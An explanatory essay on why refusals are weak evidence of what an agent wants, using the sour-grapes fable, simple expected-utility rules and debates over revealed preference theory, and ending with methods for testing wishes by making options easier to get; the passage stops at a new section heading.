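# Sour grapes: inferring preferences from choices when beliefs also drive behaviour

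## Why walking away does not show what an agent wants

"Sour grapes" is an English idiom for disparaging something one has failed to get. It comes from Aesop's fable about a fox and a bunch of grapes, which philosophers and economists have since used to illustrate a problem of inference. People constantly infer what an agent wants from what it does. Shops do this from purchases, universities from applications, and friends from who turns up. An agent can be a person, an animal, an organisation or anything else that acts on its beliefs and desires. Such inferences are less reliable when the agent does nothing, because several different states of mind can lead to the same inaction, and in some of them the agent wants the thing very much.

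In the fable, a hungry fox jumps for grapes high on a vine, cannot reach them, and walks off with a disparaging remark. No text by Aesop himself survives, and the remark differs between retellings. Bovens (2021), in *Self-Management*, compares several of them. In Phaedrus's first-century Latin version, the fox tells the grapes that they are not ripe yet. In Walter Crane's nineteenth-century picture book, he says he has no taste for grapes. In La Fontaine's seventeenth-century French version, he calls them good for low-lives. Bovens classes these, in that order, as changes of belief, taste and what he calls frame. In a change of frame, the fox learns nothing new and his tastes stay the same, but he starts to dwell on an unflattering side of eating grapes. Bovens's everyday example is a smoker who finds the shop closed and remarks that smoking is bad for him anyway, which he knew all along.

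Now suppose an observer comes round the corner just as the fox is leaving. At least five accounts fit what the observer sees:

- He never wanted the grapes.
- He wants them as much as ever but thinks he cannot reach them.
- He now believes that these grapes are sour, though he likes sweet ones as well as he did before.
- His taste has changed, and he no longer cares for grapes of any kind.
- He only says that they are sour. Aphra Behn's verse retelling of 1687 has this fox, who is grieved at heart and puts on "a careless smile".

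Readers of the fable know the fox wanted the grapes because they saw him jump for them. Someone who arrived later and saw only the fox walking away couldn't rule out that he never wanted them. Most people who use records of behaviour are in the same position. For example, a university's list of applicants doesn't include people who considered applying but didn't.

It matters which account is true. Richard Holton, in his preface to the 2016 edition of Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), points out that a fox who believes ripe grapes are sour is mistaken, while a fox who has simply stopped wanting them is not. Elster calls the second fox's preference adaptive, meaning that it changed because the fox believed the grapes were out of reach. Tasting one grape could correct the first fox's belief, but it would do little to restore the second fox's desire.

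An agent may also fit more than one account. Bovens imagines a friend who always flies from New York to Boston and pities those who take the train. A year later, after her company has changed its policy, she takes the train and finds it quite nice. She may now think that flying takes six hours door to door rather than four, she may have grown to like trains, or she may have started thinking about carbon emissions. Bovens expects that the explanation is typically a bit of each.

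### A rule for when an agent tries

Keeping the accounts apart takes a few definitions.

- A *preference* is an agent's ranking of outcomes by how much it wants them, as distinct from what it expects to get.
- *Value*, written v, is how much better the agent would find having the option than not having it.
- A *feasibility belief*, written p, is the chance the agent gives to getting the option if it tries.
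- A *quality belief* is what the agent expects the option to be like once it has it.
- The *cost of trying*, written c, is what the agent pays for the attempt, whether or not it succeeds.
- A *refusal* is any decision not to pursue an option, including simply not applying or not asking.

The fox's p is a belief and can be wrong. The forum post *Overly convenient clusters* suggests that he might have been able to get the grapes with a ladder or a hook. If he never thinks of using one, his p stays low however good his real chances are, and he decides whether to try based on p.

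An agent that tries pays c for certain and gains v with probability p. On average, then, trying is worth p × v − c, and walking away is worth nothing, so the agent tries when

p × v > c.

This is a simple case of expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty. It assumes that the agent can compare v and c on one scale and that an attempt either succeeds or fails completely.

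Suppose a jump takes effort c = 2. An eager fox values the grapes at v = 10 but thinks his chance of reaching them is only p = 0.1, so he expects 0.1 × 10 = 1 from a jump and walks away. A lukewarm fox, who jumps much better, thinks his chance is p = 0.9 but values the grapes at only v = 1, so he expects 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and also walks away. Both foxes behave the same way and expect almost the same from jumping, yet the eager fox wants the grapes ten times as much. Provided that a jump is equally hard for both, this means the eager fox would put in up to five jumps' worth of effort for grapes he was certain to get, and the lukewarm fox up to half a jump's worth. Walking away shows only that v is at most c ÷ p, which for the eager fox is 20, twice his actual v.

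The rule also explains the earlier jumps, which the late observer did not see. With v = 10 and c = 2, jumping is worthwhile as long as p is above 0.2. The fox might start with an estimate of 0.5. Each failed jump lowers his estimate, and he gives up once it falls below 0.2, though v can stay at 10 throughout.

Labour statistics contain the same ambiguity, because people who are not looking for work may still want it. In October 2026 about 105 million people in the United States aged 16 and over were outside the labour force, which means that they neither had a job nor met the official test for seeking one. The survey behind the official figures includes a question about whether they want a job, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *The Employment Situation* (2026) that 6.0 million of them currently did. Of those, 448,000 were "discouraged workers", who want work, are available for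 it and have looked for it in the past year, but are not looking now because they believe that there are no jobs for them. They correspond to a fox that is eager for the grapes but has a low p.

They are also fewer than one in 200 of the people outside the labour force, so we shouldn't assume that hopelessness is the usual reason for not looking. But the definition is narrow, since it leaves out anyone who gave up more than a year ago. The survey also relies on what people say, so it counts a respondent who still wants a job but has stopped admitting it among the people who never wanted one.

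### What goes into v

So far v has been a single number, which is too coarse for the fox who thinks the grapes are sour. A fox wants a particular bunch because he believes it is sweet. Philosophers call this kind of desire extrinsic, and Spohn notes in *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail* that such desires change when the beliefs they depend on change. Suppose ripe grapes are worth 10 to the fox and sour ones nothing. If he is sure the bunch is ripe, he acts on v = 10. If he thinks there is only a one in ten chance that it is ripe, he acts on v = 1, exactly like the lukewarm fox, although his taste for grapes has not changed.

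Now that the belief about quality is separate, we can assign numbers to all five accounts. The numbers below are illustrative, and the cost of a jump is still 2.

| Account | Worth of ripe grapes to him | Chance he gives to ripeness | p | p × v, high vine | p × v, vine within easy reach (p = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never wanted them | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Wants them, cannot reach them | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
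| Believes they are sour | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Taste has changed | 1 (once 10) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Only says they are sour | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

Every entry for the high vine is below 2, so all these foxes walk away. The fox who only says that the grapes are sour has all the same numbers as the fox who openly admits defeat, and the two differ only in what they say.

Theorists disagree about how fundamental the distinction is between a changed belief and a changed taste. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* starts from the economist Gary Becker's idea that people's basic tastes are fixed. On the strictest of the three models, new information explains every change in preference, so Crane's fox, who no longer wants grapes, must have learned something about them. The most general model allows preferences to change for other reasons too. The distinction is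 useful under either model to someone trying to work out what the fox wants, because evidence about this bunch of grapes can undo a belief that they are sour, but there may be no evidence that would restore a lost taste for grapes.

A more awkward objection is that p and v may not be separate quantities. In *Either, Or. Exploration of an Emerging Decision Theory*, Fioretti (2009) reads the fable as one in which the fox learns something about his chances by jumping and missing, but revises his opinion of the grapes. Expected utility theory requires an agent to judge the odds and the prize independently before multiplying them, and Fioretti argues that people do not judge them independently. He cites experiments in which people rank two bets one way when they choose between them and the other way when they name a selling price for each, apparently because choosing draws their attention to the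 odds and pricing draws it to the prize. He also quotes the mathematician Glenn Shafer, who held that goals are more attractive when they are feasible.

Shafer's point seems right, but the rule still holds. It only requires the agent to have some p and some v when deciding, even if one helped produce the other. But it is unsafe to carry v from one situation to another, because the fox may not want grapes exactly as much under a low vine as he did under a high one. The experiments with bets raise a more serious problem. If the ranking changes with how the question is asked, there may be no settled v to discover for some options, and any v reported for them would partly reflect the question.

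### When failing has a price of its own

The cost c falls on everyone who tries. Some costs fall only on those who try and fail, and embarrassment is the obvious one. Write f for the cost of failing. An agent that tries now gains v with probability p, loses f with probability 1 − p, and pays c regardless, so it tries when

p × v − (1 − p) × f > c.

Suppose a fox is keen on the grapes and fairly confident of reaching them, with v = 10, p = 0.5 and c = 2. When he is alone, he expects to gain 5 from a jump and lose 2 by making it, so he jumps. Now suppose other foxes are watching, and he would lose a further f = 8 if he missed in front of them. His expected gain falls to 5 − 0.5 × 8 = 1, which is less than 2, so he walks past. He still wants the grapes as much as before and is just as confident of reaching them. With these numbers, he stays on the ground whenever f is 6 or more.

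The penalty for failing, f, lowers the expected gain most for agents who doubt themselves. If f is 8, it takes 0.8 off the expected gain of a fox that puts its chance of success, p, at 0.9, and 7.2 off that of a fox that puts it at 0.1. So a group of agents who have learned to expect failure can appear to an observer to want unusually little.

Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Ariely (2010), in *Matching and Sorting in Online Dating*, apply the same rule to real refusals. They model whether a man on a dating site writes to a woman whose profile he has opened. Let M be what a match with her is worth to him, and S what it is worth to stay single and keep looking. If he writes, he pays c, and he ends up with M if she accepts or with S − f if she does not. He therefore writes when

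p × M + (1 − p) × (S − f) − c ≥ S.

Subtracting S from both sides leaves p × (M − S) − (1 − p) × f ≥ c. This is the rule above with M − S in place of v, except that he also writes when the two sides are equal. Their example is an unattractive man who does not write to a very attractive woman because he thinks her "beyond his reach", though he would ideally like to match with her. A researcher who inferred from his silence that he was not interested would get his preferences wrong.

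The danger turned out to be small on the site they studied. Once a user had paid the subscription, each further e-mail took only the effort of writing it, or of pasting in an old one. Anonymity probably softened rejection, which was common anyway: 71 percent of men's first e-mails and 56 percent of women's got no reply. In a companion paper, *What makes you click?* (2010), the same team tested whether users were shading their true preferences and found no evidence of it. So the gap between wanting and trying varies with the setting, and may almost disappear where c and f are very low.

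However, Hitsch and colleagues assumed that users judge their chances correctly, which let them estimate p from actual reply rates. If a man wrongly thinks he has no chance, his p is far below the reply rate for men like him, and someone using the model would again mistake his silence for a lack of interest.

### An order of work

A good first step in explaining a refusal is to write down the rival explanations, with a rough p, v, c and f for each. People do not test explanations they never listed, and "he doesn't want it" tends to be the only one they list.

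The next step is to make success likelier, trying less effortful or failure less harmful, while leaving the option itself unchanged. The last column of the table gives the expected results when the vine is brought within easy reach. The fox who wanted the grapes all along expects to gain 10 and lose 2, so he comes back. So does the fox who only said that they were sour, at least if nobody who heard him say it is watching. The fox who never wanted them, the one who thinks them sour and the one whose taste has changed all expect to gain 1, so they keep walking. *Three Analyses of Sour Grapes* (Hill, 2007) treats sour grapes as a problem about how an agent's decisions in different situations relate to each other. This step is weak because it relies on such a relation. The fox's behaviour under the low vine is evidence of what he wanted under the high one only if moving the vine has not changed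 what he wants.

The next step is to measure the fox's beliefs, for two reasons. First, he acts on his own estimate of p, the chance of reaching the grapes, so his response to a lowered vine doesn't show what he wants unless he has noticed the change. Second, among foxes who keep walking, asking whether the grapes are ripe, or better, offering a bet on it, identifies those who think the grapes are sour.

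That leaves the fox who never wanted grapes and the fox who has stopped wanting them. Once the vine is low, every number that describes their present state is the same for both, so testing what they now want or believe cannot tell them apart. Only evidence from before the refusal can, such as a witness who saw one of them jump for the grapes.

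## Can preferences be read off choices alone?

Economists' standard way of finding out what people want has long been to look at what they choose. They use the term *revealed preference* both for inferring preferences from choices and for defining preferences by choices. The approach goes back to Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 set out to explain what consumers buy without mentioning utility, which most economists of the time thought nobody could measure.

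Samuelson's main requirement was consistency. Vredenburgh (2023), in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences*, states his key condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference: if a consumer buys bundle B when she could have had bundle C, then she buys C only when B is not available. Clarke (2016), in *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics*, gives an example of choices that satisfy this condition. Eve faces four menus: lobster or steak, steak or salad, lobster or salad, and all three together. She takes lobster whenever it is available and steak otherwise. It is natural to infer that she likes lobster best and salad least. If she took lobster when the only alternative was steak, but took steak when salad was also on the menu, no fixed ranking would fit her choices unless she was indifferent between lobster and steak.

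Later economists built on this. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) describes how Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1950 that somewhat stronger conditions on choice have the same consequences for consumer demand as the older utility theory. In 1967, Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases. Economists now use such functions to predict what people would choose from menus they have not yet faced.

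Samuelson's axiom already accounts for refusals of things a person can't afford. If Eve passes up lobster when it costs more than she has, her choice doesn't count against lobster, because it wasn't available to her. This works well in a shop, where an economist can look up the price and often the customer's budget, but there is no similar way to look up how high a fox thinks he can jump. If the observer assumes the fox can reach the grapes but the fox thinks he can't, the observer will conclude that the fox prefers going without them.

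### Evidence of preference, or preference itself

Hardly anyone disputes that choices are evidence of preference. A more ambitious claim is that a preference is nothing more than a pattern of choice, so that "Eve prefers lobster to steak" is just a short way of describing what she orders. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended something close to this in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). Hausman (2011), in *Revealed-Preference Theory*, quotes their remark that in the standard approach "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonymous. Ken Binmore, another defender, denies that people choose things because they prefer them, and holds that we attribute preferences to people because of what they choose.

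If choices are only evidence of preference, other evidence, such as the fox's obvious disappointment, can outweigh his refusal of the grapes. But if a preference is only a pattern of choice, there is no further fact about what the fox wants, and his disappointment can at best help us guess what he would do on some other occasion.

### Hausman's investor

The philosopher Daniel Hausman has argued against the ambitious claim for more than twenty years. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, concluded that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. Berneman (2016), in *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*, sets out the central argument using an investor who buys one stock rather than another. To explain her purchase, we need to know both that she wants higher returns and that she expects them from this stock. If she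 still wanted higher returns but expected them from the other stock, she would buy that one. Given suitable beliefs, any set of choices is consistent with any set of preferences.

Different preferences can lead to the same choice when they are paired with different beliefs. Suppose an investor buys stock A rather than stock B. She might want to make money and expect a return of 8 percent from A and 5 percent from B. She might want to lose money, perhaps to spite her heirs, and expect 2 percent from A and 5 percent from B. Or she might not care about money, but want to support solar power and think that A is the solar company.

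The same goes for refusals. Leaving aside any extra penalty for failing, walking away shows only that v is at most c ÷ p, so an observer can't put an upper limit on v without a lower limit on p.

We usually know roughly what people believe about the things they buy, and most people who buy shares want to make money. Hausman accepts this. In a passage that Berneman quotes, he says that choice can reveal preference with little difficulty if we take beliefs as given. He objects only to concluding from this that choice *defines* preference.

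Researchers who get people's beliefs wrong can also misread their preferences. Individual investors tend to sell winning stocks too soon and hold on to losing ones too long. A popular explanation is that they hate to realise a loss, which is a preference. According to Ohio State University's *Beliefs Drive Investors More than Preferences, Study Finds*, the finance researcher Itzhak Ben-David and a co-author found evidence that these investors act mainly on their beliefs about where a stock is heading. An adviser who accepted the popular explanation would try to change how investors feel about losses, when they may need better forecasts.

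Berneman thinks Hausman concedes too much, because choices can misrepresent preferences even when we know the chooser's beliefs. In his example, an investor wants high returns and expects them from soybeans, but buys a mutual fund because of a slip or a rush of emotion. Someone who knew only her expectations and her purchase would infer that she likes low returns. One could reply that the purchase shows what she really believed. Berneman points out that nobody could then know her beliefs before she chose, so they would not help us interpret the choice.

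Hausman (2023) also observes, in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, that people's preferences about who wins explain their votes, even though no single voter chooses the winner. If preferences existed only between options that a person can choose, voters would have no preference about the result. Similarly, the fox could not want grapes that he cannot get, and "sour grapes" would describe nothing. This seems to me to rule out any definition of preference in terms of *actual* choices, and most recent defenders of choice-based definitions use hypothetical ones.

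### What the defenders have in mind

The blog post *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015) quotes the core of Gul and Pesendorfer's own argument, which is about evidence. They argue that economic data consist of choices, so a new theory proposed on psychological grounds either predicts new behaviour, which economists can test against choices, or predicts none and adds nothing.

This demand is fair, and claims about belief can meet it, since a fox who merely thinks the grapes are out of reach should come back once he sees the vine lowered. But a belief is still distinct from the choices used to test it. It is also unclear whether standard economics could pass a stricter version of the test. Schipper, an economist at the University of California, Davis, replied to Gul and Pesendorfer that standard economics has content that no general choice procedure can reveal.

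Clarke's defence is more careful. He rejects the idea that only choices count as evidence, and he accepts that preferences in the everyday sense are more than patterns of choice. His claim is about what economists commit themselves to when they use a model. A physicist who models a ball on a frictionless slope need only believe that friction is negligible. Similarly, an economist who writes that Eve prefers lobster need only believe that she would choose it in certain circumstances, including some that never arise. Clarke reads models this way to protect them from psychologists' criticisms of claims that economists never meant to make.

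Clarke explicitly leaves Hausman's argument about belief aside, but his definition of preference bears on it. On that definition, Eve's preference consists in what she would choose if she were guaranteed either outcome, which makes p equal to 1. So the eager fox does prefer having grapes to going without, in Clarke's sense, because he would take them if somebody handed them to him. This result is sensible, but it means that his walking away from the high vine no longer reveals his preference, since nobody had guaranteed him the grapes.

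Vredenburgh defends revealed preferences as explanations. She takes a preference to be a disposition to choose the same option across a type of situation, whatever the agent's psychology. Her example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two groups, "dogs" and "cats", live on a grid. A dog with a threshold of 0.4 stays put if at least 40 percent of its neighbours are dogs, and otherwise moves. The groups separate when everyone's threshold is above a third, while lower thresholds produce a random pattern. The model explains the separation without any account of why the animals move. Vredenburgh argues that such explanations can be better than psychological ones when many different motives would produce the same behaviour.

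She is right about that kind of question, since it may be possible to explain why a city is segregated while ignoring differences between residents' motives. But those differences matter when explaining why a particular resident moved out, because dislike of the neighbours and a mistaken belief about falling house prices call for different responses.

Beck doubts that preferences can causally explain choices if they are nothing more than choices themselves. He is answering an earlier form of the argument, from Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*. Suppose a woman chooses coffee over tea, and also chooses a coin flip that might win her coffee over one that might win her tea. If her preference for coffee explains her choice of coin flip, and that preference is just her first choice, then changing the first choice alone ought to change the second. But if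 somebody jogs her arm so that she picks up the tea, whatever made her reach for the coffee is still there, and it will still lead her to bet on coffee. Beck concludes that preferences are states that produce choices. A defender can reply that jogging her arm leaves her disposition intact, but a disposition that survives a contrary choice is more than the choices on record.

### Describing options as the agent sees them

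Thoma (2020) addresses the problem of belief in *In defence of revealed preference theory*. She concedes that economists need some facts about the mind, but only to describe the options the agent is choosing between. Preference itself can still be defined in terms of choice.

Hausman discusses Thoma's proposal using an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala. Tony and Vincent both go to Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it better than Pizza Vesuvio. Tony prefers Vesuvio but wrongly believes that it is closed. Thoma's approach correctly excludes Vesuvio from Tony's options, so his dinner at Bella Napoli is not evidence that he prefers it to Vesuvio. The older theory would count both restaurants as options and wrongly imply that he does.

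Hausman replies that Tony and Vincent no longer make the same choice, because one chose Bella Napoli over Vesuvio and the other chose it with Vesuvio shut, and nobody can see this difference by watching them eat. He adds that to find out what Tony believes, we have to assume something about what he wants. Even when Tony tells us that Vesuvio is closed, we learn his belief only if he wants to tell the truth. Hausman also counts a hypothetical choice as a claim about the mind, because it is a prediction about what someone would choose if he believed that he had certain options.

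Another difficulty is deciding how much to include in the description of the options. An agent believes countless things about any option, most of them irrelevant. According to Beck, Thoma would include a feature whenever believing it present or absent would change what the agent chooses. Beck objects that these are exactly the features the agent cares about. An economist who follows the rule is therefore using information about the agent's motives to describe the options.

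Beliefs also come in degrees. In Schwarz's *Objects of revealed preference*, someone who would rather have an apple than a banana suspects that the apple is made of wax. Whether he takes it depends on how strongly he suspects this and how much he would mind getting wax. His menu is wrong whether or not it lists "an apple". Schwarz considers describing the option as a gamble that yields an apple if the thing is real and a lump of wax if it isn't. This is an improvement, but he thinks finding the right description of an act is still an unsolved problem in general.

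If we describe the options of the eager and lukewarm foxes from the previous section as gambles, we make no mistake about either fox, because each prefers staying on the ground to the gamble in front of him. But we still can't say which fox wants the grapes more without knowing which gamble each thought he was facing. Thoma's proposal replaces a question about what the foxes prefer with one about what options they thought they had. This is useful because it tells an observer what to find out, but it doesn't provide the answer.

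Some economists in the revealed preference tradition routinely include beliefs in their models of choice. Federico Echenique, for example, works with models in which investors behave *as if* they held certain beliefs about the chances that one stock will beat another. The problem of separating preferences from beliefs also arises for choosers that don't have a human mind. Hausman now accepts Guala's point that committees, animals and robots can have preferences too, in the sense of dispositions to choose that depend on what they take to be true.

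### Assumptions that behaviour cannot check

Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, argue that inferring preferences from choices always depended on assumptions that no behaviour could verify, even before beliefs were considered and even for perfectly rational agents.

Their example is deliberately absurd. A woman always chooses cake over painful death. Does it follow that she is better off if we give her cake than if we kill her? Only if her ranking is the same whether or not she has a choice. Write u(x | M) for how good it is for her to end up with x when the available outcomes are M. Suppose that

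u(death | {death}) > u(cake | {cake}), but

u(cake | {cake, death}) > u(death | {cake, death}).

Suppose a person likes death best when it is imposed on her, and cake best when she has a choice. We only see her choose when she has a choice, so we only see her choose cake. Asking her to choose between a future with only cake and a future with only death doesn't help, because both outcomes are then available to her. Everyone rejects this hypothesis because it is ridiculous, since nothing she does could refute it.

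Lowering the vine relies on the same kind of assumption, that moving it does not change what the fox wants. A fox who wants grapes only while they are hard to get would ignore a low vine, just like a fox who never wanted any. Ruling out the first fox is often reasonable, though less obviously so than the assumption about cake.

Good assumptions can also make behaviour more informative. Köszegi and Rabin imagine someone betting on a fair coin. After six heads in a row, she arranges to get blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails in a row, she arranges the opposite. If she simply enjoys betting on a change, we learn nothing about her taste in berries. But if she believes the gambler's fallacy, that a run of heads makes tails more likely and vice versa, we can infer that she prefers blueberries, because both times she put them on the side she thought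 likelier.

Köszegi and Rabin choose the gambler's fallacy as their explanation because it fits how people behave elsewhere, including how they bet money, which is one way to measure belief. This seems the right standard. Every reading of a choice assumes something about what the agent believed, and the assumption that she knew exactly what was available deserves as much scrutiny as any other. The problem is even harder if agents may also plan badly, since a formal proof shows that behaviour alone cannot determine what such agents want.

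### "They could easily get it, so they don't care"

Outside economics journals, people use revealed preference mostly to accuse each other of insincerity. They argue that if someone says they want X and could easily get it by doing C, but doesn't do C, then they don't really care about X.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to two arguments that infer preferences from choices. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that employers who say they want clever staff could give applicants IQ tests, and since they look at school records instead, cleverness can't be what they want. Another economist, Robin Hanson, argues that people who say they want to help the distant future could save money for it, and almost nobody does. Mowshowitz agrees with Caplan's conclusion about employers, at least above some threshold of ability, but thinks the argument is bad. He rejects both Hanson's argument and its conclusion.

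Mowshowitz's main complaint is that people have to believe C would work. Someone who cares about the distant future may reasonably doubt that money put aside today will survive confiscation, or that whoever ends up with it will spend it well. People may also find C awkward, suspect hidden drawbacks, or never have heard of it. He also thinks people mostly do what others around them do rather than search for the best way to get everything they care about, so a missed opportunity is weak evidence of indifference.

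Most of this fits the rule for when an agent tries. Suppose, for illustration, that a test costs an employer 50 and a better recruit is worth 1,000 to him. If he thinks the test has only a 4 percent chance of finding him one, the expected benefit is 40, less than the test costs, so he doesn't buy it. An observer who concludes that he values a better recruit at less than 50 is wrong by a factor of more than 20. The observer has assumed that the chance of success, p, is 1 and that the test's price is the whole cost of trying, c. Mowshowitz's last point doesn't fit the rule, because an employer who never considers the test hasn't made this calculation.

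Several readers defended a weaker version in the comments. One argued that because IQ tests have existed for about a hundred years, employers who still don't use them look more indifferent. Mowshowitz agreed that refusing something well known, easy to copy, reasonably priced and clearly effective is much stronger evidence than a single missed chance. In the example, if the employer has come to think the test has at least an even chance of working, his refusal shows that a better recruit is worth less than 100 to him. But other readers disagreed about the facts, including whether American employers avoid the tests because they fear being sued for discrimination.

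Another commenter suggested that revealed preference is better at showing what motivates people than what they care about. This weaker claim seems useful, because saying "employers are not motivated to test applicants" stays close to the evidence and leaves open whether the reason is indifference, doubt or habit.

The argument is weakest when success depends on what other people do. In another of Guala's examples, which Beck discusses, Tony gives nothing towards the neighbourhood's Christmas fair because he believes nobody else will give, and he is sorry that there will be no fair. Vince gives nothing because he hates Christmas fairs. A visitor who says the neighbours would pay for a fair if they wanted one is right about Vince but wrong about Tony. If every resident were like Tony, there would be no fair even though everyone wanted one, and no resident would have had the chance to choose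 whether the whole street paid.

In *A Verdict on Mindless Economics*, Caplan calls evidence about the mind intrinsically relevant to economics, so he does not think that only behaviour counts. His disagreement with Mowshowitz is about how much we can infer from a particular refusal, and evidence about what employers think of the tests could help to settle it.

### The excuse that always fits

A low p can explain a refusal, but if we use it to explain every refusal, we can't test what people say they want. Suppose a man says he would love to play the piano but can't afford one. A friend gives him a piano, and he says the neighbours would complain. She finds him a digital keyboard and headphones, and he says he is too old to learn. Any of these beliefs would excuse him, and each may be true. But each appears just when he needs it, and if he can always produce another, nothing he does will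 count against his claim to want to play.

*Overly convenient clusters*, the forum post that suggested a ladder for the fox, is mostly about beliefs of this kind. In one of its examples, someone has already said many damaging things in public and tells himself that saying more couldn't make things worse. This belief spares him the effort of being careful, and he hasn't checked whether it is true. One reader of the post suggested treating "I can't change this" as a claim that needs positive proof and regular challenge.

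Another reader asked how someone with a toolbox of explanations for everything could explain anything. The reply came from a later book by Elster, who says we should refute the most plausible rival explanations and also derive new facts from our own, preferably ones nobody had noticed, and check them. If fear of the neighbours is what keeps the man from playing, he should play when they go on holiday. One failed prediction doesn't prove that he is making excuses, because he may have another real obstacle. But he should be able to say in advance what would get him to the keyboard. If those conditions are met and he still doesn't play, it becomes much more likely that he doesn't want to play very much.

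## Testing the wish by making the option easier to get

A refusal shows that v is at most c ÷ p, so an observer learns more about an agent's wishes from a refusal when the agent thinks its chances are better. If c = 2 for a jump, the limit on v is 20 for a fox who puts his chance at 0.1, but only about 2.2 for one who puts it at 0.9. An observer who knows only that p is between 0.2 and 0.6 has to use 0.2, which gives a limit of 10.

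A penalty for failing, f, raises the limit, which becomes

v ≤ (c + (1 − p) × f) ÷ p.

If other foxes are watching and f is 8, the limit rises from 2.2 to 3.1 for the confident fox and from 20 to 92 for the doubtful fox. So when the doubtful fox doesn't jump while others watch, we learn almost nothing about how much he wants the grapes.

An attempt sets a lower limit on how much the fox values the grapes. If failing carries no penalty, a fox who jumps when p = 0.1 must value them at more than 20. Taking a long shot is therefore good evidence of a strong wish, and it is good evidence of a weak one when someone turns down a near-certainty.

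### How much one refusal should change an observer's mind

Few observers know p and c well enough to calculate a limit, but they may have a rough idea of how often agents who want something try to get it, and they can use that instead.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 foxes, half want the grapes. The vine is high, so only 20 percent of the foxes who want grapes jump for them, and the foxes who don't want grapes never jump. That makes 100 jumpers and 900 foxes who walk past, of whom 400 want the grapes. An observer should put the chance that a particular fox wants grapes at 50 percent before seeing what it does, and only slightly lower, at 44 percent, after seeing it walk past.

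If the vine is low enough that 95 percent of the foxes who want grapes jump, 475 foxes jump and 525 walk past. Only 25 of those 525 want grapes, so seeing a fox walk past lowers the chance that it wants grapes from 50 percent to about 5 percent.

In general, if t is the share of agents who try among those who want the option, and u is the share who try among those who don't, a refusal multiplies the odds that the agent wants the option by (1 − t) ÷ (1 − u). This factor is 0.8 under the high vine and 0.05 under the low vine. The starting odds also matter. If an observer has good reason to be 90 percent sure that a fox loves grapes, the starting odds are 9 to 1, and a refusal under the low vine still leaves the chance at 31 percent.

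Repeating a weak test may add little evidence, because a fox who thinks the grapes are out of reach on Monday will probably think so on Tuesday. If the same 400 discouraged foxes stay on the ground every time, the chance that a fox who refuses wants the grapes is still 44 percent after the tenth refusal. If each refusal under the high vine were independent evidence, ten of them would lower that chance from 50 percent to about 10. Similarly, someone who has not applied for promotion in ten years may have formed one opinion of her chances and never revisited it.

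Making an option too easy to get also weakens the test. Suppose the grapes hang at nose height, and 60 percent of the foxes who don't particularly like them take some anyway. Then a fox who takes grapes is only 61 percent likely to have wanted them.

### How to run the test

A *favourable setting* makes trying more worthwhile without changing the option, as lowering the vine does. Suppose a woman never auditions for her town's choir, and the conductor wonders whether she would like to sing in it. He can find out using a favourable setting.

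1. Change one thing at a time. He could reserve a place for her, which raises p. He could accept a recording instead of an evening audition, which lowers c, or hear her in private, which lowers f.
2. Keep the choir the same. Admitting everybody would raise her chance too, but it would also change how the choir sounds, and she might not want to join that choir.
3. Check that she has noticed the change and believes it.
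4. Where possible, raise p in steps and note where she first tries.

If the conductor changes everything at once and she turns up, he learns that she wants to sing, which may be all he needs to know. This is a stronger test of the wish than changing one thing at a time, but he would have to make the changes separately to learn which obstacle had kept her away.

Raising the chance of success, p, in steps lets us estimate the value, v, that an agent places on the option from its yes-or-no choices. Suppose that an attempt costs c = 2, there is no penalty for failing, and an agent refuses at p = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 but tries at 0.4. The refusal at 0.3 means v is at most 2/0.3, or about 6.7, and the attempt at 0.4 means v is above 2/0.4, or 5. Smaller steps narrow this range, and an agent that first tries just as p reaches 0.4 has v = 5.

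This calculation goes wrong if failing carries a penalty, f, that the tester doesn't know about. An agent with v = 9.5 and f = 3 also starts trying at p = 0.4, because 0.4 × 9.5 − 0.6 × 3 = 2. The tester would put its v at 5, little more than half the true figure. Repeating the test with a different c exposes the mistake. If f were zero, halving c to 1 would halve the switching point to 0.2. With f = 3, it falls only to 0.32. The two switching points give two equations, which the tester can solve to get v = 9.5 and f = 3.

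In repeated tests of one agent, earlier steps can affect later ones. A fox who has just missed may trust himself less, and a person who has said no three times may say it a fourth time to be consistent. A tester with many agents can avoid this by making each one a single offer, with a randomly chosen chance of success. The shares in this example are invented, and c is 2 throughout.

| Chance of success | Trying pays if v is above | Share who try |
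|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 10% |
| 0.4 | 5 | 35% |
| 1 | 2 | 60% |

Since 35 percent of the agents try when the chance of success is 0.4 and 10 percent try when it is 0.2, about 25 percent must have a v between 5 and 10. The 40 percent who refuse even when success is certain have a v of 2 or less. An observer who saw only the first row would see 98 percent refuse and might conclude that hardly anyone was interested.

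### Finding out how much an agent wants something

In the most favourable setting, success is certain and the agent gives up nothing by trying. If it still refuses the option, it does not want it. But accepting shows only that it wants the option at least a little, as when people take free pens.

One way to learn more is to add a price and raise it. If the woman would pay 30 pounds for a term in the choir but not 40, her v lies between those two amounts. People who expect their answer to set the price have a reason to understate what they would pay, so experimenters often ask for a limit first and then draw the price at random. The limit decides whether the person buys, but the draw decides how much she pays. (Scoring rules, which reward people for stating their beliefs accurately, do a similar job for p.)

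Charging a price brings back the problem it was supposed to solve, however, because some people refuse to pay 40 pounds only because they can't afford it. To avoid this, the conductor could offer the woman a choice between guaranteed free places in the choir and in a pottery class on the same evening. Her choice would then depend on which she likes better, not on how much money she has. This doesn't show how much she would pay to join the choir, but offering her a series of alternatives whose appeal is known can show roughly where the choir ranks among them.

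### When an easier option is no longer the same option

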